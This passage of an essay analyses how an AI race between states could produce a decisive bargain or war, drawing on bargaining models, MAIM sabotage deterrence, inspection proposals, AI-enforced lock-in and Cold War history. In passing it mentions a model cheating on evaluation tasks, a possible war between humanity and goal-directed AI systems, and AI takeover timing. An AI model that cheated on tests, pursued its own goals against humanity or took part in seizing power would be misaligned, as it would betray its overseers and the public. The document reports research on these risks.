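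Two states could also publish every detail of their best systems without learning whether either could disarm the other, since neither can rehearse a first strike. Better AI would not remove all the uncertainty. Fearon gives an example in his chapter in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and Perry World House. If a general privately tosses a coin to choose a line of attack, no AI system can know the choice until the order goes out.

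### How private information can lead to war

War destroys things that both sides want, so there should usually be a deal that both prefer to fighting. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) gives private information as one reason the two sides sometimes fail to find it. Each side knows things about its own strength that the other does not, and has a reason to misrepresent them.

The philosopher Simon Goldstein applies this model to AI in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025). Two sides dispute a pot of resources, and the winner of a war takes whatever the war does not destroy. If each side has a 50% chance of winning and a war would destroy 20% of the pot, each would get 40% of the pot on average by fighting. Any split that gives both sides more than 40% is therefore better for both than war.

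Now suppose that one side puts its chance of winning at 80% and the other puts its own at 60%. The first wants at least 64% of the pot and the second at least 48%, which adds up to 112%, so no split will satisfy them both. In general, no deal is possible if

(p₁ + p₂)(1 − d) > 1,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two sides' estimates of their own chances and d is the share that a war would destroy. If they agree about the odds, p₁ and p₂ add up to 1 and there is always a deal. If d is 20%, the estimates can add up to 125% before the room for a deal disappears.

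The more destructive a war would be, the more the two sides can disagree about who would win and still reach a deal. If it would destroy more than half of what they are fighting over, a deal is possible even if both are certain of winning. If it would destroy only 5%, a deal is impossible once their estimates of their own chances of winning add up to 106%. AI could make this less destructive case more likely. A state might expect to win by disabling its rival's computers, with little damage to anything it hopes to gain. A small disagreement about who is ahead could then prevent a settlement.

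The two sides cannot solve this just by telling each other how strong they are, because each would gain by exaggerating. A strong state may also prefer to stay silent. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite Meirowitz and Sartori (2008), who argue that states keep their capabilities private to get better bargains, even when this makes war more likely. Some capabilities, like the hidden way into a command network discussed earlier, disappear when their owner proves they exist.

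### Why the odds are harder to judge with AI

Goldstein mainly considers a conflict between humanity and AI systems that have their own goals and roughly human-level power. He thinks the odds in such a conflict would be unusually hard to estimate. Nobody knows how to infer a system's chance of winning a war from its score on a multiple-choice test. Humans have never fought a war with AI systems that could serve as a guide, and familiar weapons may not work, since a nerve agent has no effect on a data centre. Developers also have little insight into how their systems form plans, and a system may behave differently in a real conflict than in tests.

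But uncertainty doesn't prevent a deal if both sides are uncertain in the same way. Two opponents who each think the odds are about even can still split the pot, even if they have very little confidence in that estimate. Goldstein accepts this, so he has to explain why humans and AI systems would disagree. They may analyse the same information differently, or people may be overconfident. Many people doubt that AI systems could ever be real agents, and a leader who thinks this way may treat victory as certain. If a war would destroy 20% of the pot, a deal with such a leader would be impossible if the AI systems put their own chance of winning above 25%.

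These reasons apply less well to two states, whose governments might consult similar AI systems and get similar forecasts. Sarah Kreps, in her chapter of the RAND collection, hopes that advanced AI will reduce misunderstandings in this way, with rivals running separate simulations under shared rules. Nobody could check such forecasts against a real war between the two states, so both forecasts could be wrong. In the bargaining model, though, even a wrong forecast can prevent a war if both sides believe it.

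Even specialists could disagree widely about a single model. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long humans take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. Suppose a model's time horizon is 10 hours if testers count the attempts in which it cheated as failures, and 240 hours if they count them as successes. If time horizons double every four months, that gap equals about a year and a half of progress. A government that trusted the low figure and a rival that trusted the high one would disagree sharply about the state of the race, even if nobody had hidden anything.

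Companies can also hold models that nobody outside has tested. In October 2026, OpenAI published mathematical results from a model it had not released. Rivals could learn from the results that the model existed and was good at mathematics, but OpenAI had chosen what to reveal and when. Rankings of released models, including those used to measure the short leads described earlier, cannot show how far ahead a company's unreleased models are.

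### Threatening to sabotage a bid for dominance

The best-known proposal for keeping the peace during an AI race depends on states' ability to judge each other's progress. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call it *mutual assured AI malfunction*, or MAIM, after the Cold War's "mutual assured destruction". A state that seeks dominance through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project, so it has little reason to try. Hendrycks and colleagues think the leading AI powers are already in this position.

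Sabotage could start with spying and then move to covert interference, such as tampering with training data or making chips fail more often. If that did not work, a rival could launch open cyberattacks on a data centre's power supply or cooling, then bomb the data centre, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI.

Under nuclear deterrence, a state retaliates after a nuclear attack, which is hard to miss. Under MAIM, it has to decide from outside whether a rival's unfinished project is dangerous enough to act against. Hendrycks and colleagues write that a state can expect an attack if *any* rival believes its project poses an unacceptable risk. The threshold therefore depends on what the most nervous rival believes, and the state building the system may not know what that is. They list defining thresholds and surveilling rival projects among the "wicked problems" that have no purely technical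 solution.

The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold has called this an observability problem. Suppose one in 20 large training runs is a real bid for dominance, and a rival's intelligence service raises the alarm for 90% of those runs and 10% of the harmless ones. In 100 runs, the service would raise about 14 alarms, nine or ten of them false, so a state that attacked after every alarm would mostly be attacking harmless projects.

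Michael Mazarr of RAND makes several objections to MAIM in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (2026). He argues that intelligence about a rival's progress would hardly ever be reliable enough to justify starting a war, partly because there is no obvious threshold for an attack. He also doubts that the United States or China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons, and argues that a state that reached superintelligence before anyone attacked could stop the attack. He expects each side to watch the other with near-paranoia, which would make misjudgements likely.

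*Superintelligence Strategy* responds to some of this. Hendrycks and colleagues think spying on most AI companies would be easy, since a single unknown flaw in the staff's phones or messaging software might be enough. An attacker might not have to hit hundreds of targets if it could quietly spoil the training run or threaten something else its rival valued. They also expect the threat of sabotage to give states leverage to demand inspections, so states would not have to rely on spies alone.

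None of this supplies a clear threshold, but a vague one has advantages. Karl Mueller, in his chapter of the RAND collection, points out that an opponent can safely come right up to an explicit red line, whereas a less precise threat might have kept the opponent well away. But with a vague threshold, a state could suffer an attack over a project it honestly considered harmless.

### Restraint and resilience instead

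Mazarr proposes that the United States and China replace the threat of sabotage with a formal commitment not to attack each other's AI programmes. Each would also try to learn as much as possible about the other's progress, keep investing to avoid falling far behind, and make its infrastructure and society harder to cripple. He argues that MAIM gets the lesson of the Cold War backwards, because peace then depended on each side's ability to retaliate after an attack, and neither lived under a constant threat that the other would strike first.

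His plan depends on superintelligence arriving in "a thousand incremental steps", and at different times in different fields. The parties would then have no decisive moment to recognise, and missing any one step would do them little harm. He accepts that a single profound threshold could change this, and that leaders who believed in such a threshold, even wrongly, might be tempted to attack.

Two parts of Mazarr's plan conflict. He wants the United States to know as much as it can about China's AI programme, but also to hide and disperse its own facilities so that nobody can destroy them. If China also hid and dispersed its facilities, each side would know less about the other. Mueller describes a similar trade-off between protecting AI facilities from attack and leaving them exposed to reassure a rival.

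### What inspectors could learn

Inspections could replace some of this guesswork, but Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe are sceptical about them in their chapter of the RAND collection. Inspectors at a nuclear power station learn very little about a country's tanks or aircraft. But inspectors verifying limits on an advanced AI model would probably have to see its algorithms, its training data and how its owner used it, which could expose military weaknesses and trade secrets. The same model might plan deliveries for a supermarket and supplies for an army. Vaynman and Volpe say that AI is therefore in a "dead zone" for arms control, where inspections thorough enough to be useful would reveal too much for states to accept.

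Hendrycks and colleagues suggest using AI systems as inspectors, though they call the idea speculative. Such a system could examine code inside the facility and report only whether the project complied with the rules. If this worked, it would answer Vaynman and Volpe's objection. But the host would need to be sure the system leaked nothing, and the other side would need to be sure the host had not tampered with it.

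Vaynman and Volpe propose the more modest aim of making military AI look different from civilian AI. The leading states and companies would form a "cartel" and require military systems to carry digital watermarks or run on separate hardware. There is a precedent in rockets. In the 1960s, the United States and the Soviet Union deployed long-range missiles and space launchers in much the same way. By the 1970s, they had moved the missiles into remote underground silos but still launched spacecraft from above ground, so observers could tell them apart.

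An inspector might learn from watermarks that a drone runs on military AI, but not how close a company's best general-purpose model was to a decisive level. Vaynman and Volpe also say that their cartel could work only if nobody could keep a secret advantage for long and being first to AGI did not let a state eliminate its adversaries. It therefore could not work in the situation where the parties would most need to recognise a decisive moment.

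Kreps suggests that governments track computing power and energy use, which would be much less intrusive than looking inside a model. A rival could then see that a data centre had doubled in size, but not that its engineers had found a way to train the same model with a tenth of the chips.

### When knowing more makes a race riskier

Better information can also make an AI race more dangerous, according to a model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winning team's AI is safe with a probability equal to that team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

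A safe win is worth 1 to the winner and a disaster is worth 0. If another team wins safely, a team gets 1 minus its *enmity*, so at an enmity of 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. For two teams, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Enmity 1, μ = 2 | Enmity 0.5, μ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 56% |
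| Both teams' capabilities | 42% | 42% |

In the first column, a team that knows nothing has a 50% chance of winning if both teams are fully safe. If it lowers its safety to 0.9, its chance of winning rises to about 55%, but its chance of winning safely falls to about 49%, so it stays fully safe. When both capabilities are public, the leader can calculate exactly how safe it can be and still stay ahead if the other team drops every precaution. With a lead of 0.3, it chooses a safety level of 0.3 and runs a 70% risk of disaster. It can be fully safe only if its lead is 1 or more.

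A team that knows only its own capability takes large risks when it is weak, so a dangerous winner is likely only if both teams are weak. If each team also knows the other's capability, the danger arises whenever the two are close. The second column shows that knowing both capabilities is nevertheless safer than knowing only one's own when enmity is low and cutting corners matters more relative to capability.

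The 0% figures have little practical use, because governments and companies know something about their own abilities. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research was close to total ignorance in 2013, when nobody knew how hard AI would be to build, but that is much less true now.

The model also assumes that the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues relax this by adding luck, so that a team's chance of winning is

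1 / (1 + exp(−m × lead)),

where m measures how decisive a lead is. With a lead of 0.5, the chance is 62% if m is 1 and 99% if m is 10. They find that public information is safer than private information unless m is high. Information still makes close rivals more reckless, but it also shows distant rivals that they can afford to compete less, and this second effect is larger when luck matters more. Someone who expects a small lead to settle the race is assuming a high m, which is the case in which openness is most dangerous.

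Neither version lets the teams negotiate. Each team chooses its level of safety once, so information can help it race but not reach an agreement. Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can make it harder to build trust, and in the bargaining model of war, shared information makes a deal possible. Two states might therefore be safer if they revealed their capabilities as part of an agreement to slow down, rather than before they had one.

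### A deadline both sides can see

A clear threshold could create a decisive moment as well as make it easier to recognise. Suppose two governments agree that the first country to finish a certain data centre will be able to automate AI research and gain a permanent lead. Satellite pictures show that one of them will finish on 1 June. The other can wait through May without weakening its position, but from June it may have nothing left to bargain with, so it has to settle or attack before then. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite a model of arming by Bas and Coe (2016) that fits this example. In that model, a rival's estimated time to completion predicts preventive war better than the existence of its weapons programme does.

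Mueller advises the leading country not to exaggerate what AI could do for its military, because fear alone can provoke a confrontation. But he notes that companies seeking investment have strong reasons to exaggerate.

Kreps sees more danger in uncertainty. She argues that states are most likely to misjudge each other in the uncertain period before AGI arrives, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in repeated crises between 1945 and 1962. She thinks it may be safer to get through this period quickly and fairly openly. But openness could also alarm a rival if it revealed that the rival was about to lose the race.

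If nobody knows where the threshold is, there may be no crisis. Suppose a government expects its rival to cross the threshold within the next 20 months, thinks each month is equally likely, and doesn't expect to be able to tell when it happens. Waiting one more month adds only five percentage points to the risk, which may seem acceptable in exchange for another month of talks. The government could decide to wait 20 times, with a sensible reason each time, and find out that it had waited too long only when its rival made a demand it could not refuse.

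## Could the result be undone later?

A government that notices the decisive moment too late, or loses the bargain, may still hope to reopen the settlement, as losers have often done. In 1919, the Treaty of Versailles limited Germany's army to 100,000 men and barred its troops from the Rhineland, but they returned in 1936. A bargain over AI would not be decisive if the loser could recover in the same way, so it matters whether advanced AI would prevent the usual ways of recovering.

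### How losers recover

The weaker side often catches up, as the Soviet Union did when it tested an atomic bomb four years after Hiroshima. Catching up could be harder with AI if the settlement gave the winner control over the supply of advanced chips, because the winner could then cut off a rival's chips before the rival's research produced anything.

Other states can also combine against the winner, as they did repeatedly against Napoleon until they defeated him. But if AI workers and automated factories let one state outgrow all the others put together, another ally or two would make little difference. A coalition would have far more leverage before that point, because the most advanced chips come from Taiwanese factories that use Dutch machines.

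Leaders die, and their successors often want something else. In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman cite the economist Bryan Caplan, who considers succession by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. They also cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg indicating that abolishing ageing would keep the average dictator in power for only four more years. If Sandberg is right, most dictators lose power for reasons other than ageing. AI systems that enforced a settlement would not age, and copies could replace any that were destroyed.

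Leaks might become more useful to the loser. Even with spies inside the Manhattan Project, the Soviet Union needed years to produce the plutonium for a bomb. An AI model's weights, the numbers that training produces, are a file, and a thief with enough chips could be running a stolen copy within days. Knowing this, the winner might replace its human staff, who can defect or take bribes, with AI systems.

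Finally, people can resist. The shah's government in Iran fell in February 1979 when the army declared itself neutral, and many other governments have fallen after their soldiers joined a revolt or stood aside. Finnveden and colleagues argue that a government with loyal AI systems in every critical post would no longer face the danger of such defections. Rebels would have to defeat all of its forces, and a large enough gap in power would make that hopeless.

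### How a settlement could last

*AGI and Lock-in* makes the much stronger claim that AI could keep a political order in place for millions of years. It assumes that AI systems can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any person. A feature of the future is *locked in* at a certain time if its long-run form was uncertain before then and far fewer possibilities remain likely afterwards. *What is lock-in* compares definitions, including a simpler one in which a property of the world is locked in if it will very probably hold for a very long time.

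The argument begins with how an institution could preserve its founders' goals. Written constitutions are short, and nobody can ask the people who wrote them about cases they never imagined. An institution could instead store an AI mind that had spent years discussing the founders' wishes with them. For each new question, the institution would start a fresh copy, explain the situation and ask for a ruling. The copy would have had no earlier chance to change its views.

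Copying protects the stored mind from damage. Suppose an institution keeps several copies on different continents, each with a 1% chance of damage in a given year, and replaces damaged copies by comparing them with the rest. With three copies, the chance of losing the majority in one year is about 0.03%. With eleven, it is less than one in two billion. This works only if damage to one copy is independent of damage to the others, so the copies have to be far apart.

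The institution also needs AI systems that keep acting on those goals. Systems that work in the world have to learn, and learning might change their goals. Finnveden and colleagues suggest often resetting the systems to a tested state, having less experienced copies supervise them, and taking a majority vote among copies with slightly different backgrounds. They think keeping the goals stable is easier than the usual problem of making AI safe, because the institution could use systems of roughly human ability and wouldn't have to keep pace with competitors.

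The last step is enforcement without human cooperation. An institution that already dominated the world economically and militarily could use AI systems to produce its energy, run its factories and command its forces, so a general strike could not stop it. It could also use AI to watch everyone. In 2022, hardware with roughly the computing power of a human brain, or more, cost about $10 an hour to rent. At that price, having an AI watch each of eight billion people full-time would have cost about $700 trillion a year, several times the world's output. If computing became a hundred times cheaper, this would fall to $7 trillion. Much less surveillance might be enough, since the institution would mainly have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, founding a rival power or escaping into space.

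These methods could also make some promises believable that otherwise would not be, like the one in Fearon's river example. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that parties with different values could jointly design AI systems that embody a compromise, then give those systems the military power to enforce it. Two states that don't trust each other's word might still sign such a deal. But they would have to get the terms right the first time, because the enforcement that made the deal believable would also stop them from changing it.

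Lock-in might not need any single bargain. An institution could start by making itself secure for a few decades, then use that time to extend its expected life to a few centuries, and so on. The paper says there might then be no sharp point at which lock-in happened.

### What could still break it

The argument assumes that an institution has no serious rival, or that most of the world's powers agree to set one up. It does not show that either would happen. If several powers remained, each could still disrupt the others' plans, and competition might favour those willing to change. Even a dominant institution could meet an equally strong alien civilization, though probably not for billions of years.

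Internal faults are a more immediate problem. Eleven copies protect against a fire in one data centre, but not against a design flaw they all share, because a majority vote would confirm the mistake. Among threats from outsiders, Finnveden and colleagues are most uncertain about cybersecurity, because a hack that could not do worldwide damage in a divided world might do so in a highly centralized one.

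A locked-in institution could also misinterpret its own goals. Suppose its founders told it to preserve democracy, and a century later it must decide whether AI systems that can copy themselves a million times should each have a vote. An old copy of the founders' adviser might have to learn so much about the new world that its answer would depend on the order in which it learned things. The institution could teach many copies, each in a different order, and let them argue. It could also refuse to consider questions that produced lasting disagreement, or even halt philosophical and technological progress. Neither policy would help if every copy shared the same misunderstanding from the start, because error correction would keep that misunderstanding intact.

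The philanthropist Holden Karnofsky used lock-in to argue that this could be the most important century in history, but later, in *Weak point in "most important century"*, Karnofsky (2021) called his treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy". *AGI and Lock-in* supplies much of the missing detail, but claims only that lock-in is feasible and admits that it cannot rule out every source of drift. It expresses the most confidence about lock-in in societies willing to stagnate.

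But a bargain doesn't have to last for millions of years to be decisive. Thirty years of reliable enforcement would outlast most of the politicians who signed the bargain and could give the winner time to make its position permanent. A serious security flaw would matter a good deal over that period, while the doubts about philosophy and aliens would matter little.

### The American nuclear monopoly

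Between 1945 and 1949, only the United States had atomic bombs. It tried once to turn that lead into a permanent arrangement. In June 1946, the financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations. An international authority would own or manage dangerous atomic plants everywhere and inspect the rest. No country would be able to use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for a violation. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working.

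The Soviet Union wanted the order reversed, with the bomb banned and existing weapons destroyed before controls began. The Baruch Plan would have let the Americans keep their knowledge of how to build a bomb while forbidding the Soviets to develop it themselves, and Stalin had already ordered a crash programme. The UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan in December 1946 by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained and the plan never took effect.

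The monopoly didn't even stop the Soviet Union from pressuring the United States. In June 1948, the Soviets cut the land routes to the western sectors of Berlin, hoping to prevent the creation of a West German state. The Americans and British supplied the city by air, and in July Washington announced that it would send 60 B-29 bombers to Britain. None of them could carry atomic bombs, and the Soviets probably knew it. Stalin ended the blockade in May 1949 without getting what he wanted.

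*The Soviet Union versus the United States*, a history of these years, argues that fear of the bomb still kept Soviet moves limited. Soviet forces could have ruined the airlift by jamming its radar, but they kept helping Western officials manage the air routes. The evidence is indirect, because few Soviet documents are available and hardly any link decisions about Berlin to American bombs. The history quotes David Holloway's judgement that the monopoly probably made the Soviet Union more careful about using force but less willing to compromise, for fear of looking weak. If so, the bomb made the kind of settlement Baruch wanted harder to reach.

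The US nuclear monopoly ended in August 1949, when the Soviet Union first tested an atomic bomb. There are three common explanations for why the United States had not taken more advantage of the monopoly.

The United States had very few atomic bombs in the late 1940s. It had two at the end of 1945, 13 in 1947, 50 in 1948 and 170 in 1949. In mid-1948, its crews would have needed 25 days to get 50 bombs ready. When General Curtis LeMay ordered a practice attack late that year, no crew hit its target. American planners thought the Soviet army could overrun continental Europe in about six months, and they did not expect atomic bombing alone to defeat it.

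Another is restraint. Truman kept the bombs out of military hands in peacetime and said he prayed that he would never have to order their use again. Others favoured preventive war, including the mathematician John von Neumann. *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile, 2000) quotes a general who advised, "If you want to prevent getting hit, hit." A commenter in the forum discussion *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* thinks the United States probably had a decisive advantage and could have kept the Soviet Union from getting the bomb, but asks to hear from someone who knows the history better.

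The third is poor information. Few American officials knew how many bombs there were, and the air force lacked detailed information about its targets. The government also saw little reason to hurry because it thought the Soviet Union was years from having a bomb. In September 1949, weeks after the Soviet test, a CIA report still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for a Soviet bomb.

The small arsenal seems the best explanation for why the United States did not exploit its nuclear monopoly, because Truman had few bombs until 1948. Better information might have led Washington to build bombs faster, but it would not have enlarged the arsenal immediately. Restraint explains more about the following years. By 1955, the United States had more than 2,000 warheads and the Soviet Union about 200, and the Americans still did not attack.

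Even after a successful attack or ultimatum, the United States would have had to keep the Soviet Union disarmed for decades, and probably stop Britain, France and China from building bombs as well. That would have taken huge numbers of inspectors and soldiers, and American voters would have had to keep paying for them under one president after another. Finnveden and colleagues think AI could do this kind of work.

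An AI monopoly might also grow much faster than a stock of bombs. The United States took four years to go from two bombs to 170, but a company can copy a finished model onto all its available chips almost at once. If the model had to build drones or missiles before it could threaten anyone, the winner would still face some of the delays that LeMay did.

### The Cuban missile crisis

In October 1962, American aircraft photographed Soviet missile sites in Cuba. President Kennedy imposed a naval blockade, and on the 13th day of the crisis the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to take the missiles home. In return, Kennedy publicly promised not to invade Cuba and secretly promised to remove American missiles from Turkey. Both men knew the crisis could lead to war, and Kennedy later put the chance at between one in three and even, according to his adviser Theodore Sorensen.

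The crisis was bounded and both sides recognized its importance, but the settlement made little permanent. The Soviet Union soon had less need for missiles in Cuba because it built hundreds of long-range ones at home, and it roughly matched the American missile force within a decade. In 1970 it began work on a submarine base in Cuba, but dropped the project when the United States objected. The two governments opened their hotline and banned most nuclear tests in 1963, and signed their first limits on strategic weapons in 1972.

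Kennedy and Khrushchev expected to keep dealing with each other, which probably helped the settlement hold. Kennedy could have broken his secret promise to remove American missiles from Turkey without contradicting anything he had said in public. But he had good reason to keep it, since he would need Khrushchev to believe him again, and he had the missiles out within about six months.

A war would have been final for many millions of people, and it could have started without an order from either leader. On 27 October, American ships dropped practice depth charges near a Soviet submarine that had lost contact with Moscow. The ships' crews did not know that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts, its captain wanted to fire, and another officer, Vasily Arkhipov, talked him out of it.

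The crisis was therefore extremely dangerous, but it would have been decisive only if it had ended in war. The bargain left both powers free to try again, so the crisis doesn't show that great powers can survive a decisive bargain.

That freedom also made it easier for Khrushchev to back down. His retreat hurt his standing, and his colleagues removed him two years later, but the Soviet Union could repair its position by building more missiles. A state facing a similar demand to shut down its most advanced AI project might accept a much higher risk of war than Khrushchev did if it expected never to catch up after agreeing.

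### Time to adapt

The nuclear powers learned slowly. The first American submarine patrol with nuclear missiles, which made a disarming strike far harder, came 15 years after the first bomb. The first limits on strategic weapons came 12 years after that. If weapons had developed ten times as fast, those first 15 years would have taken 18 months, less time than the American and Soviet governments spent negotiating the limits.

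The 2026 RAND essay *Time Allowed for Adaptation in Nuclear Strategy—That Won't Hold for AGI* argues that the nuclear powers could take their freedom of action for granted while they worked out what the new weapons meant, but that with AGI, the United States and its rivals may have to build the arrangements that protect this freedom in advance.

Existing nuclear weapons may not give states enough time either. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that these weapons only let a state invest in better ways of guaranteeing retaliation. A state without comparable AI could not develop them fast enough and would eventually lose its power, even if it was safe from attack at first.

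A state also has to notice that it needs to adapt. In 1949, paper filters on American aircraft collected radioactive dust from the Soviet nuclear test, and Washington knew within weeks that its nuclear monopoly was over. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* doubts that there will be an equivalent way to detect superintelligence, and expects people to accept only gradually that it exists.

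Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. The Cold War is a poor guide to how long adaptation to AI would take. But if the pace is unknown, a state loses much less by preparing early and having decades to adapt than by waiting and having only months.

### Degrees of reversibility

Settlements differ in how long the loser has to wait and what it needs in order to recover:

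| Time to reopen | Example | What the loser needs |
|---|---|---|
| Months | A trade truce that expires in January | Another meeting |
| A few years | A treaty limiting data centres, with a right to withdraw | The money and chips to rebuild |
| Decades | A peace that disarms the loser and lets the winner inspect it | New industry, new allies or a distracted winner |
| Centuries or longer | A division of resources that AI systems enforce and nobody can alter | A fault in the systems |
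| Never | A war that wipes out one side | Nothing can help |

A settlement's written terms do not always show whether it could be undone. The 1972 treaty on missile defences let either side leave on six months' notice, and the United States did so in 2002. A treaty on AI could contain the same clause. But the right to leave would not help a state that had dismantled its data centres if rebuilding them took three years and its rival could gain a permanent lead in one year.

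A settlement can also become harder to reopen even if its terms stay the same. Suppose a ten-year deal gives one country 60% of the world's AI chips. In the first year, the other country might be able to renegotiate by threatening to withhold materials. By the fifth year, the first country's AI systems may have found substitutes for those materials, so the threat would no longer work.

Human parties are easier to remove permanently than AI systems. If a company shuts down a model and later finds that it treated the model unfairly, it can start the model again, even years later, but only if it has kept a copy of the weights.

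## If there is a decisive bargain, when would it be struck?

A party can lose its influence over an outcome long before anyone visibly wins. A chess player who loses a rook on move 20 may play on until move 50, but against a good opponent the game is already lost. Kokotajlo argued in 2020 that the date to worry about is the *point of no return*, when people lose the ability to do much about an AI takeover, and that this could come years before the takeover itself.

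A state could also lose its chance to bargain before formal negotiations begin. Suppose one state's AI systems take over its weapons research in March, and by June its rival can no longer stop it or catch up. In December the leader presents its demands, the two governments meet, and the rival signs. The rival had nothing left to bargain with after June, even though the December meeting looks like the decisive bargain. To get better terms, it would have had to make a deal or attack in the spring.

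### Fighting before the balance shifts

In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), the political scientist Robert Powell explains that a state might choose war at that earlier point, even if both sides know everything relevant and know that war is wasteful, because the rising side cannot commit itself to keeping a bargain once it is stronger.

Suppose a prize is worth 1 in each of two periods to whoever holds it. A declining state would win a war today with a probability of 0.7, and fighting reduces its payoff by 0.1 a period, so war now is worth 2 × (0.7 − 0.1), or 1.2. Its rival is getting stronger and wants to avoid war for now. The most the rival can hand over today is the whole prize, worth 1. In the second period, the rival will give only as much as the declining state could then get by fighting.

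| Declining state's chance of winning in period two | Value of fighting in period two | Most that peace can offer over both periods | Better choice today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.4 | Peace |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.2 | Either |
| 0.1 | 0 | 1 | War |

In the last row, the rival would be willing to promise more. If it promised to hand over 0.3 in the second period, peace would be worth 1.3 to the declining state, and the rival would keep 0.7. If the rival also loses 0.1 a period in a war, it gets only 0.4 by fighting now, so both states would do better with this deal than by fighting. But the declining state knows that the rival would break the promise, because the rival could get 0.8 by fighting in the second period.

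The table assumes that the rival dictates terms in the second period. Powell's limit is more generous, because a rising state can credibly promise to concede anything it could not win by fighting. That adds 0.2 to each figure for peace, so war is unavoidable only if the declining state's chance falls below 0.1. Between 0.1 and 0.3, the choice depends on how the two sides expect to divide what they save by not fighting.

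Powell also gives a condition for a contest with no fixed end. If the rising side's chance of winning makes a single permanent jump of Δ, and both sides are patient enough, they fight if

Δ(1 − d) > d,

where d is the share of the prize that a war would destroy. If war would destroy 20%, the jump has to be more than 25 percentage points. At 5%, a jump of just over 5 points is enough, and at 50% or more no jump is large enough. An AI-enabled attack that did little damage would therefore make a preventive war more tempting.

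The risk of war depends on how far power shifts within one round of bargaining. If war would destroy 20% of the prize, a shift of 50 percentage points in one round would lead to war, but ten shifts of 5 points would not. The declining state has no reason to fight earlier than it must, so the most dangerous time is the last round before a large shift, provided the declining state can see the shift coming.

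Learning more about a rival can bring that time closer. Britain made concessions to Hitler in the 1930s partly because it was unsure how much he wanted. After he occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia, Powell writes, the British government grew more confident that it could not satisfy him on terms it would accept. Firm evidence that a rival's AI project was about to succeed might have a similar effect on a government that had been hoping for the best.

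Powell describes another route to war, one that doesn't require a jump. Suppose keeping up with a rival's AI weapons costs a state 3 units every year, indefinitely. At a discount factor of 0.95, the present value of that cost is 60, so a war that would end the threat for good at an expected cost of 50 would be cheaper. The state could start the war in almost any year, and nothing about AI would determine which one.

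### What leaders would have to believe

Powell's model shows when a state would have reason to attack, but not whether AI is likely to create such a situation. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) examines that question through three scenarios and concludes that war is unlikely in absolute terms.

In *Import AI 430*, a newsletter on AI research, Jack Clark (2025) quotes a later version that RAND published. The RAND version finds that an attack is most likely if leaders believe AGI will bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be rapid and the first state to get AGI to keep its advantage. Leaders would also consider whether an attack would work, what they would lose by attacking, and whether they expected to fight the rival or face its extreme demands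 eventually anyway. If AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, they may think they have time to catch up.

According to RAND's *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, a state is more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop someone else from getting one. The most dangerous time would then be after the first AGI exists but before the second. Katzke and Futerman expect it earlier, before anyone has superintelligence.

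A monopolist might well be more willing to attack than a state trying to prevent a monopoly, because it would have seen what AGI can do, while the other state would be relying on a forecast. Its new weapons might also make an attack less risky. But the United States did not attack during its nuclear monopoly, which fits the finding that war is unlikely. The study's comparison is based on reasoning about scenarios, since there has never been an AGI monopoly.

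*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) gives a simpler reason to doubt that states would attack. Policymakers have no experience of superintelligence and little concrete evidence about it, so they are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. It is hard to imagine them going to war with a nuclear power over work that looks harmless.

However, a government that doesn't believe in superintelligence also has no reason to bargain over it. If it changes its mind only when a rival demonstrates such a system, it may already have passed its point of no return. The disbelief that keeps it from starting an unnecessary war would then also have made it miss the chance of a useful deal.

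### If nuclear weapons still protect the loser

Fearon doubts that getting AGI first would be decisive. In his chapter of the RAND collection by Kreps and colleagues, he argues that AGI would not make it safe to invade a nuclear power or to coerce one over its vital interests.

Like Winter-Levy, he thinks the side that cares more can prevail over a stronger opponent by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. North Korea has less than half South Korea's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. He therefore doubts that rapid growth from AI would give one state control over another nuclear power.

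His case goes beyond the usual points about hiding submarines and missile launchers. If AI made the oceans transparent, states could move missile submarines into large lakes, such as Lake Superior or Lake Baikal. If AI produced a near-perfect missile shield, they could smuggle small nuclear devices into a rival country, as criminals already smuggle drugs. These responses would create their own dangers, especially if a hidden device went missing.

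Fearon also expects rivals to have time to respond, because even a brilliant AI-designed weapon would need factories and trained forces. He accepts that the defender may need time to adjust too.

He recognizes one clear exception, an AI that could control the minds of a country's leaders. But he objects to arguments that assume AI could do anything the laws of physics allow. On that assumption, he says, the only rational policy would be to destroy all research on such AI immediately, by force if necessary. The decisive time would then be now, and racing to build such a system would make no sense, because nobody could trust even their own government with it.

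If Fearon is right, nobody could predict when a decisive confrontation would happen from the timing of AI progress. He thinks a planned nuclear first strike is unlikely, and worries more about a crisis in which two governments each fear the other will strike first. Such a crisis might be over Taiwan, for example, and have little to do with which country was ahead in AI.

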